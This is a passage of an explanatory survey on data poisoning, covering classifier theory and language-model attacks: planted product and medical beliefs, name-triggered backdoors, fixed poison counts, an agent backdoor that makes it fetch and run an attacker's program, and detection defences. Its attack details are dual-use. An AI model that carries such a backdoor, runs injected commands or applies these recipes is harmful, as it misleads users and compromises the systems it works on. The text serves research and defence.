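In *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning*, Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody show that if the attacker's budget $b$ grows more slowly than the number of examples $m$, a learner with enough data can make its error arbitrarily small and certify most of its predictions. The learner divides the data into $\sqrt{bm}$ parts and trains one voter on each. With a million examples and 100 poisons, that makes 10,000 parts of 100 examples each, and the poisons reach at most 1% of them. If the budget grows only as the square root of $m$,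 more data makes each voter more accurate and also reduces the share of voters that the attacker can reach.

The outcome is very different if the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, however small. In an example by Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, points lie on two parallel circles in three-dimensional space, with positive labels on the upper circle and negative labels on the lower one. The learner looks for a plane through the origin that separates them. The attacker flips the labels on a short arc around the target and on the opposite arc of the other circle. A tilted plane fits the altered data perfectly, so the learner can't tell from the data alone that labels were flipped. With enough examples, any learner that would become arbitrarily accurate on clean data gets nearly every target wrong, because the attacker can choose a new arc for each target.

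This result is consistent with the bound of $\eta \cdot d$, even though that bound is small here because $d$ is only 3. The learner behind the bound never becomes arbitrarily accurate. Each of its voters trains on a part of the dataset whose size depends only on $\eta$, so the voters don't improve as the dataset grows. They see too few examples to learn a pattern that covers such a short arc, whether the pattern is genuine or the attacker's. A learner accurate enough to pick up rare genuine patterns will also pick up false ones of the same size. Experiments by Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody agree with this. Convolutional networks, which had high ordinary accuracy, were more vulnerable to targeted poisoning than simpler methods.

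Real data are often noisy, so even the best available classifier makes some mistakes. Let $\mathrm{OPT}$ be its error. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* proves that a learner that makes no random choices can't guarantee an error much below $2 \cdot \mathrm{OPT}$, even against small amounts of poisoning. If the best classifier is wrong 5% of the time, the attacker can force such a learner to be wrong about 10% of the time on some data. Chornomaz and colleagues (2025) show that a randomised learner can avoid this doubling and keep its error within roughly $\sqrt{\eta d}$ of $\mathrm{OPT}$, even if the attacker can see its random choices.

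## One topic or one trigger phrase in language models

The attacks and guarantees so far concern classifiers. A language model reads and writes text, and people can word the same question in many ways. An attacker who wants a chatbot to favour one car maker can't know which words a customer will use, so making the model fail on one exact sentence would be nearly worthless.

The nearest equivalent of targeted poisoning is therefore making the model give false or slanted answers about one topic. The attacker picks the topic before training, and anyone who asks about it may get such an answer, however they phrase the question. Because nobody can list all the affected questions in advance, this is technically subpopulation poisoning. A backdoor in a language model works much as it does in a classifier, with a phrase or context as the trigger.

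Language models process tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, mostly from the web. For a document with tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the loss is

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P\left(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}\right)$$

A poisoned document adds terms to the total loss, just as a mislabelled photograph does for a classifier. But pretraining text has no separate labels, so the distinction between clean-label and dirty-label attacks does not apply. After pretraining, developers turn the model into an assistant through shorter stages called post-training. These usually include both fine-tuning on example conversations and preference training, in which the model learns to favour the better of two answers. Anyone can publish text on the web, but few outsiders can alter post-training data, so an attack on pretraining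 is useful only if its effect survives the later stages.

### Both kinds of attack in one design

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested both kinds of attack under the same conditions. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. Poisons made up 0.1% of the tokens. Each poison imitated a chat between a user and an assistant, in the format of one of five existing models but never the format the poisoned model later used. The researchers then fine-tuned each model and gave it preference training, all on clean data.

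| Attack | Trigger | What the attacker wants | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Yes | The model writes gibberish | Gibberish for up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Context extraction | Yes | The model repeats the text it was given, which may be private | Leaked more than a hand-written request did, except in the smallest model |
| Jailbreaking | Yes | The model obeys harmful requests | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |
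| Belief manipulation | No | The model prefers one product, or gets one fact wrong | A consistent bias towards the attacker's choice |

For the last attack, the researchers chose 50 pairs of competing products and 50 factual comparisons, such as which of two mountains is taller. They wrote 50 questions about each pair, put answers to 40 of them in the training data and kept ten for testing. Let $y^+$ be an answer that favours the attacker's choice and $y^-$ one that favours the alternative. The attack succeeds on a question $x$ if

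$$P(y^+ \mid x) > P(y^- \mid x)$$

These test questions were new, unlike the test photographs in most of the image experiments, so the bias had to carry over to other wordings.

The results don't show which kind of attack is stronger. A model with no preference between two printer brands would pass the belief test about half the time, whereas a clean model rarely writes gibberish, so Zhang and colleagues report belief results as an increase over the clean model's. The belief test also compares only two prepared answers, and a model might prefer $y^+$ to $y^-$ but write something else when a user asks.

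The amounts of poisoned data are also hard to compare. If one model was trained on poisons for all 100 beliefs in equal shares, as the design suggests, each belief had about a million tokens, or 0.001% of the data. The gibberish attack persisted even when its poisons made up 0.001% of the data, but the researchers didn't repeat the belief attack with fewer poisons.

The two attacks differ in how easily a tester could find them. Without the trigger, models poisoned to write gibberish were indistinguishable from clean models on the researchers' measure. A planted belief needs no trigger, so anyone who asks about the topic can see it, but a tester still has to think of asking.

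### False medical information

Alber and colleagues studied medical misinformation, a more dangerous kind of false belief, in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. According to NYU Langone, the medical centre where members of the team work, they simulated an attack on The Pile, a public collection of training text, by adding false medical text generated by AI. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the study's result for vaccines, where replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with 2,000 false articles increased harmful content by 4.8%.

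That effect is small compared with a backdoor that works almost every time, but it can reach any patient who asks about vaccines. According to NYU Langone, the standard medical benchmarks did not reveal the poisoned models. A benchmark can miss errors confined to a few topics, just as a test on clean photographs can miss a backdoor.

An attacker with access to the model itself can insert false medical information more directly. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* inserted incorrect biomedical facts by changing just 1.1% of a model's weights, and tested the method on 1,025 such facts. The errors spread into the model's answers, but its performance on other biomedical tasks held up. A language model can therefore be made wrong about one subject without obvious damage elsewhere, though this was model poisoning and doesn't show that false articles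 would have such a precise effect.

The false text also has to reach the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted under a web page would do so. They simulated the whole route and posted nothing on live sites. About 3.4% of the pages they sampled had comments, text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters that developers use to select training text:

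$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

An attacker who chose pages at random would therefore need to try about 190,000 to get 250 poisoned documents into the training data. Advertisements, another way to put text on other people's pages, failed because the extracted text didn't include their content.

### Names that people use without knowing

A trigger can be a phrase that ordinary users type, setting off the backdoor without knowing it. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) used the names of products and films as triggers. In one experiment, they made a film-review classifier treat any sentence containing the title of a James Bond film as positive. A company that used such a model to measure public opinion would conclude that everyone who mentioned the film liked it.

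With 50 poisons in a training set of 67,439 examples, the attack succeeded on all 100 negative test sentences containing the title. The researchers then removed the title from the poisons, so that a search for the title would not find them. To choose replacement words, they simulated one step of training and estimated which words would best preserve the effect, much as MetaPoison did with pixels. Success fell to 49%. In both versions, overall accuracy fell by no more than 0.1 percentage points.

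Text generation was harder to control. After Wallace and colleagues added 150 poisons that didn't name the iPhone to a small language model's training data, nearly 20% of the model's continuations of "Apple iPhone" contained something negative. A similar number of poisons made a German–English translator render the German for "iced coffee" as "hot coffee" more than 40% of the time. Poisons that contained that German phrase worked every time once there were more than 30 of them.

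One of the main differences between a backdoor and targeted poisoning is that a backdoor attacker needs access to the input. This difference disappears when the trigger is a name. Because the name also identifies a topic, one way to tell the two attacks apart would be to test the model on text that refers to the topic without using the name. If a reviewer wrote "the latest 007 film", a backdoor tied to the exact title should stay inactive, while a false belief about the film should still affect the result.

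Neither study ran this test. All of Wallace and colleagues' test sentences contained the trigger, and the example questions in Zhang and colleagues' belief experiment name both of the things compared. What looks like a belief could therefore partly be a reaction to a pair of names. One answer suggests a broader effect, because a poisoned model asked whether Texas is larger than California answered no and gave false areas for both states that supported its answer. But this is one example, and the training data may have contained similar figures.

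### A near-constant number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that installing a backdoor depended on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the training data. Developers train larger models on more text, but this did not make them harder to attack. The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and scaled the amount of text with the size of the model. In all of them, 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a backdoor, while 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

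Souly and colleagues chose a narrow behaviour, writing gibberish after a trigger phrase, partly because they could measure it without any fine-tuning. They used perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably degraded, and successful attacks produced rises of more than 200.

They found the same pattern for two other behaviours. In one test, they continued pretraining an existing model so that it would switch from English to German after a trigger. In another, they fine-tuned a chatbot to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the amount of clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned examples that attack needed.

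The earlier calculation of a trigger's weight in a classifier may explain this. Examples without the trigger drop out of the sum, so adding more of them doesn't directly weaken the association.

This reasoning doesn't apply to a topic. The web already contains many accurate pages about vaccines, and a larger training set will usually include more of them. Training on each one makes the model less likely to repeat the false claim, so 250 false articles should have less effect as the dataset grows. Graf and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They increased model and dataset size together while keeping the poison's share of tokens constant, and the bias after pretraining stayed roughly the same, particularly at higher shares. But they didn't test a fixed number of documents, so it is still unknown whether planting a belief requires a fixed count or a fixed share.

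### Surviving later training

Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training. Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned samples into the data.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a backdoor through every stage of training an agent, a model that carries out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. They pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, then put the models through clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The attacker wanted the agent to issue a command that would download and run a program from the attacker's server.

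They compared two triggers. One was a rare string of characters that the attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the name "anthropic", which a user at that company might type in an ordinary request. The table gives results after all training. For the first figure in each cell, a prompt is a success if any of 32 sampled answers contained the command. The second figure is the share of individual answers that contained it.

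| Model size | File path with the company's name | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% / 0.7% | 2.1% / 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% / 10.9% | 4.0% / 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% / 50.9% | 10.5% / 1.8% |

The 32-sample figure is relevant to an attacker who gets many attempts, and the single-sample figure to what one user risks on one request. Together they also show that some prompts were much more vulnerable than others. If every prompt with the rare string had a 1.8% chance per answer, 32 attempts would succeed about

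$$1 - (1 - 0.018)^{32} \approx 44\%$$

of the time. The measured rate was 10.5%, so the successes must have been concentrated in a minority of prompts.

Results also varied between training runs. For the middle-sized model with the file-path trigger, the 32-sample rate ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across three runs.

The two triggers appeared in different kinds of request, which may partly explain why the path trigger looks far stronger. Requests with the company's path asked the agent to set something up, where downloading a program is a natural step. The rare string appeared in unrelated tasks, from which the researchers had excluded requests to download or install anything. Clean models never issued the attacker's command in either test, so poisoning caused the behaviour. However, the controls for poisoned models were general command-line tasks and the rare-string tasks without the string,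 so they don't show how a poisoned model would respond to the same setup requests with another company's path.

The agent's behavior generalized to new paths. After fine-tuning, the largest model's rate was 92.0% on paths that weren't in the poisons and 92.2% on paths that were. The attack also depended heavily on the form of the poisons. Documents that stated the link between trigger and command as fact produced the results in the table. When the poisons were instead imitation chats in which an assistant issued the command, the 4-billion-parameter model reached only 3.2% for the path trigger and 0.0% for the rare string. Hu and colleagues suggest that stating the rule gives the model a belief it can act on in many situations, while clean conversations in later training easily overwrite an imitated response.

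They also tried smaller amounts of poisoned data, but only with the rare string. With 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the data, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command in at least one of 32 answers for 1.4% of prompts. Souly and colleagues produced gibberish far more reliably with a tenth as many documents. The attacks differ in too many ways to say whether the more complicated behaviour or the later training was responsible for the weaker effect.

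Other evidence on persistence is mixed. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, safety training removed the measurable effect of the jailbreaking backdoor, although the trigger still made the model's answers less coherent. Graf and colleagues found that fine-tuning weakened planted preferences more in larger models. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues' backdoor, however, was more effective in larger models. These opposite trends might reflect a difference between topics and triggers, but the experiments also used different models, poisons and later training.

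### When clean data strengthens the attack

Clean data can also make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a language model to answer in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but a model can pick up traits from such data if it starts from the same parameters as the model that wrote them. When they fine-tuned a fresh copy on 5,000 of these lists, it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary number lists written for other users to the training data, it answered in German to 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't.

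Every poisoned example contained both a number list and the name, so training could link German to either one. Clarke and colleagues propose that training tends to attach the trait to the task because the task makes up much more of the example than the name does. An ordinary conversation with Michael doesn't involve number lists, so the name doesn't trigger German there. When the training data also includes clean number lists without the name, only the name reliably predicts German.

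They express this in a simple regression model. Let $n_p$ be the number of poisoned examples, $n_c$ the number of clean ones, and $q$ a number from 0 to 1 for how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how strongly training resists changing the weights on the task and on the trigger. The share of the trait that appears in conversations with the trigger is

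$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

Using 5,000 poisons alone gives about 3% with the illustrative values $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises this to 76%, while adding unrelated data ($q = 0$) leaves it at 3%. In the number-list experiment, replacing all the clean lists with general instructions did reduce German answers to 0%.

The effect also appeared in a classifier of handwritten digits. The training data included 500 poisoned images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch and the label "7", and correctly labeled, unpatched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The network labeled other patched digits "7" only 9.8% of the time. Adding 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 raised the rate to 60.5%, while adding the same number of clean images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered it to 6.2%. Gu and colleagues' BadNets recipe already includes clean images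 of the digits it patches, because it keeps the original of each one.

Contrast between training examples can also determine whether an attack affects all prompts or only those with a trigger. In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues found that training a model on risky financial advice made it give harmful or hostile answers to all kinds of prompts. When they added a trigger to those examples and mixed in general instructions, the model behaved this way only when the trigger was present.

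These experiments fine-tuned two small language models on poisons that the researchers had made, so they don't show how common the effect is in pretraining. Not all backdoors need added clean data, since one of the models learned to answer in German from 50,000 poisoned lists alone. But developers who test a suspicious batch of data by training on it separately can miss a backdoor, because the batch may have no effect until it is combined with the rest of the data.

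### Which defences carry over

Developers can filter text as they filter photographs, but fluent poisons are hard to detect. Wallace and colleagues ranked training sentences by perplexity, expecting their awkward poisons to stand out, but the 622 highest-perplexity examples out of 6,970 included only 18 of the 50 poisons. Ranking examples by their distance in feature space from misclassified test sentences worked better, but finding 42 poisons still required inspecting 1,555 examples, and the defender had to know the trigger phrase already. Stopping training early weakened the attack but lowered accuracy somewhat, and a defender who doesn't know about the attack can't tell when to stop.

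Some developers have another model rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the signal from gibberish attacks and from attacks that make a model repeat its instructions, both of which Zhang and colleagues had tied to triggers. But about two-thirds of the planted claims about products survived, since a rewriter that preserves a document's meaning also preserves its false claims.

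Versions of trigger reconstruction exist for language models, but when poisoning plants a false belief about one topic, there is no trigger to recover. The voting methods that certify predictions are impractical for models this large. With Deep Partition Aggregation, guaranteeing a prediction against 250 added documents would require at least 500 separately pretrained models.

*DualSentinel* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) is a closer successor to STRIP, which looks for unnaturally stable predictions. It also uses entropy, but computes it from the probabilities that a model assigns to its most likely next tokens as it writes. When a backdoor forces the model to write a fixed text, the entropy stays very low for many tokens in a row. A correct answer to a factual question can also have low entropy, so the method then adds an instruction that changes the task. A normal answer changes with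 the task, but a forced one does not. Pang and colleagues report almost perfect detection with almost no false alarms and little extra computation.

Their method should suit Hu and colleagues' fixed command, but probably not a backdoor that produces random gibberish, which has no fixed text for the method to follow. It isn't designed for false beliefs either, because a model that wrongly favors one printer can express this in many ways and will stop mentioning it if the user asks about something else.

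A defender can look for false beliefs by checking the model's claims against known facts. Alber and colleagues compared medical answers with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships, such as those between drugs and diseases. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that this caught 91.9% of harmful answers and that 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. The check works whether or not the attack has a trigger, but only on subjects with settled facts, so it can't be used for most questions about which product is better.

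For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend checking commands before they run, limiting the agent's permissions, and asking a person to confirm risky actions. These measures don't depend on finding the poison or the trigger, because the attack does no damage until the computer runs the command.
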